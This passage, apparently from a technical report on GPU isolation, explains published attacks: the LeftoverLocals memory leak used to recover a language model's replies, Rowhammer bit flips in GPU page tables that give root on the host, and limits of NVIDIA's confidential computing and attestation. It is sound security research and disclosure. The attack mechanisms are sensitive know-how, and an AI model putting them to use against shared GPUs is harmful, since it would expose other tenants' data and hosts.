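| Imagination | PowerVR GE8320 | Only zeros | No leak seen |
| Intel | Integrated GPU in a NUC mini-computer | Only zeros | No leak seen |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Only zeros | No leak seen |

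The last three vendors each had only one device in the test, and Imagination's result was unrepresentative. Two days before the public announcement, Google told the researchers it had seen the leak on other Imagination GPUs. Imagination had already sent its customers a fix in December 2023. The researchers themselves observed the leak on three other vendors' devices, while the evidence for Imagination's GPUs comes from Google and Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were unaffected. Intel did not reply, but CERT/CC lists it as unaffected.

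NVIDIA's GPUs had the same flaw a decade earlier. Di Pietro and colleagues tested a Tesla C2050 and a GeForce GT 640, using only ordinary calls to NVIDIA's software. One process copied a known sequence of numbers into shared memory 50 times while another read that memory and recovered the whole sequence in order. The leak worked only while the first process was running, because NVIDIA's software cleared the memory just before the process exited. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that such findings may be why the newer NVIDIA card did not leak. Intel may also have been warned by an earlier flaw. Wang and Oswald describe an Intel integrated GPU that did not clear registers and shared memory when it switched between programs.

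### Recovering a language model's replies

To find out what an attacker could learn from the leak, the researchers ran a 7-billion-parameter language model on the RX 7900 XT using llama.cpp, an open-source program for running such models. A listener in another process recovered the model's replies accurately enough for a person to follow them.

The model has about 33 layers, and the listener can capture some of the data each one leaves behind. Sorensen and Khlaaf put the total at 181 MB per query. That is almost exactly 33 times the capacity of the GPU's local memory, so it is probably an upper limit rather than a measurement. They estimate that about 80 MB of it would be model weights. This is too little to copy the model, but they assume it is enough to identify which publicly available model the victim is using. The attacker could then download it.

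To recover the text, the attacker needs to capture only the input to the final layer. In a talk also titled *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen (2024) gave the size of that input as 4,096 numbers, which fit in the local memory of one compute unit. The layer has about 131 million weights, far too many to capture this way, but the downloaded model contains them. The attacker can use these weights and the captured input to repeat the last calculation and obtain the next piece of text.

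Some words in the recovered replies were repeated, missing or wrong. In one example, the listener produced "Facebook" by mistake in a passage that mentioned other technology companies. The researchers describe the recovered text as "high fidelity" but give no error rate.

They also replaced one of the routines in the victim's copy of llama.cpp with their own, which kept the whole input to the final layer in local memory. The original routine did not. They argue that a well-optimized program would normally work this way, and that a more complex attack could succeed without the change, but they did not demonstrate that attack. The change does not affect the marker test, which shows that local memory leaks regardless of what a particular victim stores there.

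Sorensen and Khlaaf saw the leak between processes on desktops and multi-user Linux servers, including between containers. They thought large cloud providers were probably safe, because those providers seldom let customers share a GPU and virtualization products such as NVIDIA's vGPU divide the chip physically. Time-sliced vGPU does not divide the chip physically, so its isolation also depends on clearing local memory. AMD later issued fixes specifically for leaks between virtual machines on two data-centre GPUs, the MI210 and MI300X, which suggests that separate virtual machines were not enough to protect tenants on those GPUs.

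### Why clearing can leave a gap

Overwriting local memory with zeros prevents the leak only if it happens before another user's routine can run. Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs, but in a separate routine that ran after the user's own. When A's routine finishes, the clearing routine and B's listener may both be waiting. If the listener runs first, it copies A's data before the memory is cleared. A test in which the clearing routine always happened to run first would show only zeros and wrongly suggest that the problem was solved.

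To close the gap, the GPU must not start anyone else's routine between the calculation and the clearing. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* describes how AMD's newer driver does this. The driver makes processes take turns on the GPU and, between turns, runs a small program that wipes local memory and the registers. No new work can start until that program has finished. This slows the GPU, especially when several processes would otherwise have run at once, and AMD leaves the feature off by default.

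Application developers can also clear local memory at the end of each routine, but the compiler may remove those writes because nothing reads the zeros afterwards. The code that uses local memory is also often in a mathematical library that the developer did not write. Web browsers have a more dependable defence because WebGPU, an interface that lets web pages run GPU calculations, initializes local memory before a page can read it. When the researchers ran a listener through WebGPU, it found only zeros, even on devices that leaked through other interfaces.

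Users can't easily check whether a fix works. A cloud customer could run the writer and the listener in two of its own containers, but if the listener found only zeros, that wouldn't prove that the fix works. The compiler might have removed the reads, the clearing routine might have happened to run first, or the containers might be on different GPUs. The customer also can't look for signs of past theft, because GPUs don't record reads of uninitialized memory.

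The owner of an AMD machine can learn more by running the same test with the isolation feature off and then on. If the marker appears only when the feature is off, the owner knows that the test can detect the leak and that the feature stops it, at least under those conditions. A tenant can't run this comparison, because only an administrator can change the setting.

### Vendor responses and patches

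Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023 and gave vendors 125 days to respond before publishing it on 16 January 2024. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the report within a week, and NVIDIA said later that month that it was not affected.

Apple did not reply until three days before publication, when it confirmed that its A17 and M3 processors contained fixes. The researchers had just retested some Apple devices and found that the iPad Air with the A12 chip no longer leaked, but the MacBook Air with the M2 still did. Sorensen still listed the M2 as unpatched in his talk later in 2024. Apple's statement to CERT/CC mentions only the M3 and A17, so owners of older devices can't tell from it whether they are protected.

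Qualcomm released a firmware update for some devices and said it was providing further updates to its customers. Many phone owners have to wait for their phone's manufacturer to pass on such updates. Google planned to include mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in ChromeOS versions due on the day of the announcement.

AMD took longest to provide fixes for all its products. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a security bulletin last revised in July 2025, the first mitigations appeared in May 2024. Drivers for its newer consumer cards, including the RX 7900 XT, followed in May and June 2025. The Windows drivers for the other two AMD GPUs that had leaked in the test were not due until October 2025, 21 months after publication. Even with the right driver, users are protected only if an administrator turns on the isolation feature. The tracking entry at the Linux company Red Hat, Keshri's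 *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (2023), still had the status "NEW" when it was last edited in September 2025, although that may only mean nobody had updated the status.

No one appears to have published a retest of the full set of devices since January 2024, so for most of them the evidence that the patches work comes from the vendors.

### Leftover data in registers and main memory

A GPU that clears its local memory may still leave data in its registers, the small stores that hold the values a thread is working on. *Whispering Pixels* (2024), which other researchers released on the day Trail of Bits announced its findings, describes such a leak in GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. NVIDIA's GPUs were affected even though tests had found no leak through their local memory. AMD also responded with *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, which recommends the same isolation feature that the company offers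 against LeftoverLocals.

Main memory can leak in the same way, even though page tables control access to it. If the driver takes a page from A and gives it to B without clearing it, B's page table is correct and B can still read A's data. Di Pietro and colleagues found this on both NVIDIA GPUs they tested. After one process ended, a second process that requested the same amount of memory received everything the first had written. They then tried to steal the key or the text from a program encrypting data on the GPU. On average, 30% of attempts succeeded on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla.

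AMD disclosed a similar flaw in its Linux drivers in February 2025. Sorensen was among those who reported it. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* covers many of the company's consumer graphics cards and processors with built-in graphics, but lists its Instinct data-centre GPUs from the MI100 to the MI300X as unaffected. Linux kernel 6.10 contains a fix.

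## Bit flips that change GPU page tables

Page tables protect a tenant only while their contents are correct. Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers published five attacks that alter data in a GPU's memory chips without writing to that data, and four of them alter page tables. The MMU, working as designed, then follows the altered table and gives one program access to another's memory.

### One wrong bit in a page-table entry

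In the earlier example of programs A and B, A's data was in physical page 812, and no entry in B's table pointed there. Suppose B's table maps one of B's virtual pages to physical page 300. The entry stores this page-frame number in binary as 0100101100. Bit 9, counting from zero at the right, is worth 2⁹, or 512. If that bit flips from 0 to 1, the number becomes 1100101100, or 812, and B can now read and write A's page. With 4 KB pages, the flip moves the mapping by 512 × 4 KB, or 2 MB.

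The MMU raises no fault, because the altered entry looks like any other. A flip in bit k moves the mapping by 2ᵏ pages, up if the bit changes from 0 to 1 and down otherwise. With 2 MB pages, a flip in bit 9 would move it by 1 GB.

An attacker gains much more if the altered entry points to a page that holds part of the attacker's own page table. The attacker's program can then write new entries and reach any page in the GPU's memory. It can also write entries that point to host memory, which only the IOMMU then protects.

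### How Rowhammer flips bits

Most computer and GPU memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it regularly. GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory, refreshes every bit within 32 milliseconds. The bits lie in rows, and the chip opens a whole row to read any part of it, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program opens the same row many thousands of times before the next refresh, some bits in the neighbouring rows can flip, a fault known as Rowhammer.

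Newer, denser chips tend to need less hammering. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite a threshold of about 139,000 openings for DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and about 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. They measured about 8,500 on GDDR6 with their most effective method.

The attacker opens only rows that its own page table allows it to use. The rows beside them may hold anyone's data, because page tables divide memory by address, regardless of which rows are physically adjacent. Many chips defend against bit flips with Target Row Refresh, which detects rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers access other rows to keep it from tracking the ones they open repeatedly.

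Rowhammer failures are unusually easy to recognize. The tester fills some memory with a known value, hammers nearby rows and reads the memory back, and any changed bit is a failure. The test needs only an ordinary user's permissions and uses only the tester's own memory. A test that finds no changed bits is much harder to interpret, because a more effective way of hammering the same rows might still flip bits.

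### GPUHammer: eight flips on one card

The first Rowhammer attacks from a GPU were on phone chips, where the GPU and processor share ordinary memory. A separate graphics card has its own memory, which is harder to attack because it takes longer to respond, refreshes quickly and may contain undocumented defences. *GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar at the University of Toronto, showed that an attack was still possible on an RTX A6000, a 48 GB GDDR6 workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out.

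They found only eight flips across the four banks (independent sections of a memory chip) they tested, but each bank had at least one. With a single flip, they cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model on the same GPU from 80% to 0.1%. One flip can do this much damage because, in a common 16-bit format for storing fractions, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768.

The attack let one user of a time-sliced GPU alter another's data, but not read it. It stayed inside the GPU, so it did not involve the IOMMU. Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let the memory repair a limited number of flips. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on stopped the attack but slowed the model by up to 10%.

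NVIDIA responded with a notice on 9 July 2025, according to a report from The Register that Nussbacher (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. NVIDIA advised customers to make sure that ECC was on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from Volta, introduced in 2017, to Blackwell. The advice was sensible given the evidence then available, which was eight isolated bit flips.

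### Three attacks on the page tables

In spring 2026, three groups independently published GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, attacks that flip bits in GPU page tables. The table below compares them with GPUHammer, using flip counts that *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) collected from the four papers.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | ECC | IOMMU | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
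| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Not involved | Changes to another user's data on the GPU |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | On | All GPU memory, then control of the host |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Off | All GPU and host memory |
| GeForge | 18 | Off | Off | Control of the host |

The small differences in flip counts between GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GeForge mean little, because individual cards vary widely. Hu and colleagues ran the same six-hour test on each of 17 RTX A6000s, and 16 of them had between 233 and 4,051 flips per GB. GDDRHammer's larger count does reflect a better method. When Hu and colleagues ran both methods on one card, GPUHammer's found 11 flips in four banks and GDDRHammer's found 379.

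An attacker needs many flips because most are useless. A useful flip must change the part of a page-table entry that holds the page's location, and it must move the mapping to a location the attacker can use. Hu and colleagues could use only 9.2% of the flips they found. Once they had a suitable flip, their program took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials to reach the host's memory. It could then read and overwrite a secret belonging to a process that never used the GPU.

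In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues also gained control of the GPU's own memory and used it to read other programs' data and alter their code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they recovered secret keys from NVIDIA's cuPQC encryption library. An attacker could therefore steal data from another tenant on the same time-sliced GPU without reaching the host.

Wan, Guo and colleagues describe the GeForge attack in their paper *GeForge*. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack alters a page directory, one of the upper levels of the page table, instead of the entries for individual pages. According to Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* (2026), it produced up to 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and gave an ordinary user a root shell, a command line with full control of the host.

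GDDRHammer and GeForge both require the IOMMU to be off. This is the default BIOS setting, according to a press report that Schneier quotes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

### Why the IOMMU did not stop GPUBreach

The IOMMU cannot block the GPU from all host memory, because the GPU has to write to buffers that the driver sets aside there for exchanging messages. GPUBreach altered the contents of these buffers. The IOMMU did not block the writes because they all went to permitted addresses.

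The driver then used the altered data as though it came from a trustworthy GPU. Suppose, hypothetically, that a buffer contains a message count and the driver has reserved space for 16 messages. If the attacker changes the count to 1,000 and the driver doesn't check it, the driver copies too much data and overwrites other parts of the kernel's memory. The researchers told The Hacker News that their changes triggered memory-safety bugs of this general type in NVIDIA's driver. The driver runs with the kernel's privileges, so they could use these bugs to write to kernel memory and obtain a root shell.

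An IOMMU checks where a device writes but cannot check whether the contents are safe. Its protection therefore depends on the driver treating everything in the shared buffers as possibly hostile. NVIDIA could help protect the host by fixing the particular bugs in software, but other tenants' data on the GPU would still be exposed. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues call for reassessing how far kernel drivers trust the GPU.

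The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and later to Google, AWS and Microsoft. CyberInsider reports that Google paid them a bounty and that NVIDIA said it might update its existing notice. All four attacks failed with ECC on, so the notice's main recommendation still applied.

### GPUThor and error correction

GPUThor, which the Toronto researchers published in August 2026, flips far more bits. They found that GPUs merge many repeated requests for the same row, so a program may open the row far less often than its code requests it, and they avoided this merging. They also found that Target Row Refresh acts much less often than earlier work had assumed, which left more time for hammering. Together, these findings let them open the important rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had.

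Lin and colleagues compared the two methods on four Ampere workstation cards with ECC off. They hammered four banks on each card, spending a day on each bank. The last column counts cases in which two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes.

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor's flips per GB | Double flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 73,000 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,000 | 15 |
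| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,000 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,000 | 53 |

The A5000 also had two cases of three flips within 16 bytes. These clusters matter because NVIDIA's ECC appears to be a standard type that corrects one flip in a block and detects two, but can introduce another error when there are three.

The reason is easiest to see in a small textbook code. Each bit has a numbered position, and the check bits reveal the XOR of the flipped bits' positions and whether the number of flips is odd or even.

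- If only bit 5 flips, the memory controller gets 5 and "odd", so it corrects bit 5.
- If bits 3 and 5 flip, it gets 6 and "even". One flip could not produce an even count, so it reports an error it cannot correct.
- If bits 3, 5 and 9 flip, it gets 15 and "odd", exactly as if bit 15 alone had flipped. It therefore changes bit 15, which was correct, and records a successful repair. Four bits are now wrong and nothing has raised an alarm.

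Lin and colleagues saw the same behaviour on their A6000 after they turned ECC on. Across four banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it silently miscorrected by changing a fourth bit and counting the error as repaired.

NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, so the researchers inferred it from a counter of corrected errors, the driver's logs and the time programs took to finish. They concluded that one check byte protects each 16 bytes (128 bits) of data. But eight check bits can correct all single flips and detect all double flips in at most 120 bits of data, so either the real layout must differ or the code must miss some double flips. The second possibility would be worse for NVIDIA's customers, since double flips are much more common than triple ones.

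On these cards, a detected uncorrectable error ends every program on the GPU and forces a reset. The researchers caused about one such error an hour on the A6000. They estimate that if each recovery took 0.3 hours, as was typical in a study of one large computing system, the machine would be unavailable about 23% of the time. After nine of these errors in one bank, caused in less than 18 hours, the card reported a fault that qualified it for warranty replacement.

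The card also stops programs too slowly. Programs already running on the GPU can continue to use the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds after the card detects an error. If that data is a page-table entry, the MMU follows it.

### Where GPUThor took control of the host

Press accounts disagree about how much GPUThor achieved. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gave an ordinary program a root shell on all four cards with ECC on. *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack "partially effective" and attacks of this kind largely theoretical.

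The paper does not support The Next Web's account. The A4000, A4500 and A5000 were cloud machines, and the provider did not let customers turn ECC on. Lin and colleagues therefore ran every test with ECC on the A6000 in their own laboratory. The paper's results are as follows:

| Cards | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Off | On | Privilege escalation through altered page tables, in 0.6 to 1.2 minutes |
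| RTX A6000 only | On | On | Root on the host, through the silent triple flip |
| RTX A6000 only | On | Off | Root on the host, through detected errors, within the 10-millisecond delay |

The researchers took over a real machine with NVIDIA's recommended protection on, so "largely theoretical" is too dismissive. But with both ECC and the IOMMU on, their success depended on one triple flip on one card. They found 26 usable detected errors, so the attack that uses those should be easier to repeat on a machine with the IOMMU off. The A5000 would probably be even more vulnerable, because it had both triple flips seen with ECC off, but nobody has published a test of it with ECC on.

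With ECC on, Lin and colleagues showed that an ordinary user could take over the host. They assumed that the attacker was the only tenant on the GPU, which made it easier to predict where the driver would place data in memory. They did not demonstrate an attack on a second tenant using the GPU at the same time, although control of the host would usually give access to that tenant's data as well.

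### What a test without flips can show

Each later attack in the series undermined a reassuring conclusion drawn from an earlier one. GPUHammer's method found 22 flips in four banks of an A6000. A tester who stopped there would have judged tens of thousands of other bits in the card to be sound, but GPUThor later flipped them. Four attacks had failed against ECC, but all four used weak hammering that rarely put two flips close together, so their failure was little evidence of how ECC would perform under heavier hammering. Hu and colleagues had warned, from experience with CPUs, that ECC was only a stopgap.

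A test can also be weaker than the tester believes. Hu and colleagues had tried directing more of their accesses at the rows nearest the target, as GPUThor does. They got fewer flips and concluded that an even spread worked best. They may have got fewer flips because repeated requests were merged and the extra accesses never reached the memory. Lin and colleagues think the same problem limited GeForge.

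These examples are relevant to the cards that have not yet shown any flips. Hu and colleagues found none on eight RTX 6000 cards from the Ada generation, which followed Ampere. They attributed this to stronger defences in a newer type of memory, GDDR6X. But GPUThor also found no flips on the L4, an Ada card with ordinary GDDR6, so the type of memory cannot be the full explanation. It also found none on two Ampere cards, the mobile RTX 3080 and the A10 (the GPU on which Jin and colleagues had identified web pages). Both use GDDR6, so the paper's appendix contradicts its statement that GPUThor worked on every Ampere card with GDDR6 in its tests. The A10's memory may have better defences, or it may need a different method.

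Most data-centre GPUs built for AI use HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips next to the processor. Evidence about these GPUs is limited. None of the five attacks has flipped a bit in HBM on a GPU. Lin and colleagues tested 1 GB of the HBM2 on an A30 and found no flips. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that produced Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips, so HBM2 is not immune in principle.

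Lin and colleagues argue that newer data-centre GPUs would still be at risk if somebody found a way to flip their bits, which is a reasonable warning but remains a prediction. From the A100 onwards, these GPUs can confine the damage from a detected error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder to crash other tenants' work. A triple bit flip that went undetected would bypass this protection. HBM3, which newer models use, has additional error correction inside the memory chips, but researchers have already defeated a similar design in DDR5 memory.

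No one has used these attacks to cross a MIG boundary either. MIG might offer some protection, because each instance has its own memory controllers and address buses, so its rows should not lie next to another tenant's. But an attacker could hammer the rows around its own page table, and an altered entry might then point outside the instance. NVIDIA has not described the check that determines whether the hardware would block that access.

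### NVIDIA's advice after GPUThor

The researchers reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and delayed publication until 25 August at its request. The Next Web dates NVIDIA's new security notice to 21 August. In a bulletin on 25 August, OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions, identified the notice as Security Notice 5873 and said the attack had no public vulnerability number. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports no patch.

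NVIDIA still recommends ECC. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, a summary of press coverage, the company also advises customers to use the IOMMU, monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted programs.

ECC is still worth having. On the A6000, GPUThor needed about a minute with ECC off. With ECC on, it needed four days to find suitable flips and another two minutes for the attack. An administrator has a fair chance of noticing the corrected errors during those four days. However, the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections, and a silent triple flip looks like a successful repair. The IOMMU blocks the version of the attack that uses detected errors, but not the one that uses a silent flip.

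Restricting untrusted programs is the most dependable measure, but it gives up the sharing that isolation was supposed to make safe. A lasting fix would probably need new hardware, such as memory that counts how often each row is opened or an error-correcting code that handles more bit flips.

Tenants also can't follow much of this advice themselves, because only the machine's administrator can change these settings. Lin and colleagues rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a provider and notified it that its cards had ECC off.

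## NVIDIA's confidential computing mode examined from outside

In the tests described so far, the attacker began as another program or tenant, and the victims had to trust the host's operator. The operator controls the hypervisor and the IOMMU, and can normally read a customer's data without exploiting any fault. A hospital that wants to run a model on patient records on a rented machine may find that unacceptable. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect a program's data from the machine's administrators while the program runs. NVIDIA introduced a mode for this with its Hopper GPUs and kept it in Blackwell.

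NVIDIA's confidential computing mode puts the isolation boundary around one tenant and leaves the host outside it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference MLSys in 2026, sets out what the attacker may do. The attacker can control the host's operating system, hypervisor and start-up firmware, read host memory, and tap PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. They can also try to install different firmware on the GPU or move it from one virtual machine to another. NVIDIA doesn't promise to keep the service available, since the owner can always switch the machine off. It also excludes attackers who open the GPU's package and probe the connections inside.

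### How data reaches the GPU

The GPU's confidential computing mode depends on a similar mode in the host's processor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines, which are a kind of trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts each virtual machine's private memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The provider typically assigns a whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine, so no other tenant can exploit a component such as MIG's shared TLB. The NVIDIA driver runs inside that virtual machine, where the host cannot reach it.

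The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through staging buffers in ordinary host memory, which the host can read. When the GPU starts up, it and the driver agree on a master secret. They derive 44 session keys from it on an H100, with separate keys for different channels and directions. In NVIDIA's design, a prompt for a language model would take this route:

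1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the prompt and places the result in a staging buffer.
2. The GPU's copy engine fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory.
3. The GPU runs the model on the decrypted prompt.
4. The copy engine encrypts the reply and places it in a staging buffer, and the virtual machine decrypts it.

The host can copy the encrypted prompt but can't read it, and if the host changes even one bit, the check in the second step fails. Resending an old message also fails, because both sides keep a running count of messages that goes into the encryption. If the host sends a copy of message 7 when the GPU expects message 9, the message doesn't pass the check.

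The protected region can take up most of the GPU's memory, for example 90%. In ordinary mode, the host can reach the GPU's memory and control registers through windows that the GPU opens over PCIe. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks access through these windows to the protected region and most of the registers. The GPU's MMU also helps prevent a compute unit that has accessed the protected region from then accessing memory outside it. The driver encrypts the commands that edit page tables for managed memory, so the host can't rewrite those entries in transit. A security processor deletes the keys and wipes the GPU's memory before anyone else can see it.

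The prompt is unencrypted while it is in an H100's memory. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA relies on access control there because it considers opening the package impractical. Wang and Oswald list memory encryption among Hopper's features, but Gu and colleagues and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) both report that the H100's memory is unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* also reports that Blackwell adds memory encryption, but this still needs confirmation because its researchers could not readily evaluate a Blackwell GPU in confidential computing mode.

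When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs have to exchange data to run it. On Hopper, a setting called Protected PCIe lets one virtual machine use several GPUs, but it leaves the NVLink connections between them unencrypted for speed. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Blackwell GPUs should eventually be able to access the virtual machine's private memory directly, without the staging buffers, but both generations still used the buffers as of driver release 590. Linux gained initial support for direct access in February 2026.

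### What outsiders could examine

Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied an H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. They controlled both the host and the virtual machine, so they could act as the malicious owner and also see what the virtual machine had sent, which a real owner could not. The study is grey-box because they modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers to record messages and keys. They used NVIDIA's patents, a conference talk and a developer forum to study the closed parts.

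| Kind of evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Direct observation | Registers the host can read, the contents of staging buffers, transfer times, attestation reports |
| Inference from driver code, intercepted messages and patents | The job of each processor inside the GPU, and the steps by which they start one another |
| None, because the code is closed | The firmware on the GPU, and most of what CUDA does with a customer's programs and data |

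The inferences are less certain than the observations. For instance, according to NVIDIA's patents, the security processor signs attestation reports, but according to the talk, a different processor that handles start-up signs them. Gu and colleagues argue that this discrepancy doesn't affect security because the customer has to trust both processors anyway. It would matter to someone tracing a fault in the signing process.

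To test the firewall, a program on the host read all 4,194,304 positions in the 16 MB window that contains the control registers, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 reads, or about 0.02%, returned anything other than zero or an error.

The firewall clearly hides most of the registers, but a register that reads as zero may be protected or simply absent. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of the 1,042 exposed positions do. A few presumably have to stay open so the host can manage the GPU, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain them. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't establish which ones the host can write to.

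### What the host could still see or change

The researchers then followed six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. The management processor in the table allocates the GPU's resources.

| Path | What the design protects | What remained exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the management processor | The contents, by encryption | Message headers and queue positions |
| Memory transfers by the management processor | The data, by encryption | Timing that depends on the size of the transfer |
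| Reports of memory faults | The contents, by encryption | A pointer that moves when the GPU logs a fault |
| Managed memory | Most commands, by encryption, and set-up commands, by signatures | The set-up channel's queue and completion signals |
| Wiping of memory | The commands, by signatures | The commands' contents and the completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

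The first finding is probably the most serious. The host can follow the driver's commands as they pass through the queue, and a command's header can reveal its type. The host can't alter the commands' contents, but it can change the queue positions, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity, but they don't report an experiment in which a GPU carried out commands in the wrong order.

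The timing finding is weaker. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but the smaller sizes were hard to tell apart. The host could learn roughly how much data was moving and when. The fault pointer reveals even less, and the researchers rate it a low risk because faults are infrequent.

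The exposed queue for managed memory is harder to assess. The host could redirect the security processor to a list of commands that the host supplies, but the processor should reject them because they lack a valid signature. In the 2025 preprint, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues classed this as denial of service, which the threat model excludes. The 2026 version of the paper classes it as a breach of confidentiality and a partial loss of integrity. Both versions present essentially the same evidence, so the classifications differ because of what the researchers counted as a failure.

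The host can't forge commands in the wiping channel, but it can tamper with the signal that reports that a command is complete. The driver might then treat some GPU memory as wiped when it wasn't. This seems to be possible because the security processor can decrypt and verify messages but can't encrypt them, so its replies are unprotected. The researchers don't know why NVIDIA designed it that way.

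None of these findings gave the host a customer's data. However, the researchers were least able to examine the path that carries the model's weights, prompts and programs. They saw CUDA obtain session keys and call encryption routines, and they made an informed guess about the rest. A tester could add a marker test like the one for LeftoverLocals by sending a long random number to the GPU through CUDA and searching the staging buffers for it. Even if the number did not turn up, NVIDIA could still have used the encryption incorrectly.

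Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. Neither version of the study includes a reply, so it's unclear whether NVIDIA considers the findings faults or plans to change anything. The researchers recommend encrypting the headers and queues as well as the messages, and making transfer times constant or adding noise to them. They noticed that newer drivers have separate keys for the wiping channel, one of which is still unused. They speculate that NVIDIA may eventually use that key to encrypt the commands.

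### What attestation adds to a test

A customer who rents a GPU remotely can't look at the machine to see whether confidential mode is on. Attestation is meant to solve this by having the GPU sign a statement of its identity, firmware and settings, which the customer's software can check before sending any data.

Each GPU has a secret key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it computes hashes of its firmware and settings. A hash is a short number that changes if the data behind it changes. The GPU combines some of these measurements with its secret to derive a second key, and signs its reports with that one. A verifier inside the confidential virtual machine then carries out three checks:

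1. It follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key back to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It uses its own copy of the final certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver's.
2. It checks the signature on the report, which contains 64 measurement records.
3. It downloads NVIDIA's list of approved values for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the measurements.

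If everything matches, the user can put the GPU into service. The CPU produces a similar signed report about the virtual machine, so a remote customer has two reports to check.

Attestation reports help show whether a laboratory's results apply to a rented chip. Gu and colleagues tested an H100 with start-up firmware version 96.00.61.00.01. A customer whose report shows the same firmware, driver and settings has good reason to think that the study's results apply. The Protected PCIe setting needs version 96.00.BC.00.01 or later, so a customer who uses it has firmware that the study didn't cover. Without attestation, the customer would have to trust the provider to report the version correctly.

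Attestation can also reveal outdated firmware. The GPU loads only firmware with a valid signature, but NVIDIA signed its older releases too, including any with faults it has since fixed. A verifier can reject those versions.

Attestation can't show that the approved firmware is free of faults. Matching hashes establish that the firmware is what NVIDIA released, and NVIDIA also supplies the list of approved values. The hashes don't cover the circuit design. If T-Head's C910 processor had a perfect attestation system, every genuine C910 would pass the check and still have the GhostWrite flaw.

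Systems built on attestation usually assume that the hardware is trustworthy. The design in *PAL*M* (2026), which attests to properties of large AI models, assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and that Intel has implemented TDX correctly. Wang and Oswald note that a customer of a TEE has to trust the manufacturer, whereas researchers can rigorously analyse the security of purely cryptographic ways of computing on private data, although these are much slower.

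### A genuine report from the wrong computer

The checks also assume that nobody else can sign as the hardware. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack on the processor's side of the system that undermined this assumption. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe placing a small circuit board between a memory module and the motherboard to record the encrypted traffic. They built their equipment for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

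The attack works because server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer who sees an encrypted value repeat at an address knows that the original data has repeated too, and can gradually build a dictionary of known values. Chuang and colleagues used this to recover the key an Intel server uses to sign for its attestation software. The server was up to date, and Intel's checks rated it as trusted. With the key, they could sign false reports for virtual machines that had no protection.

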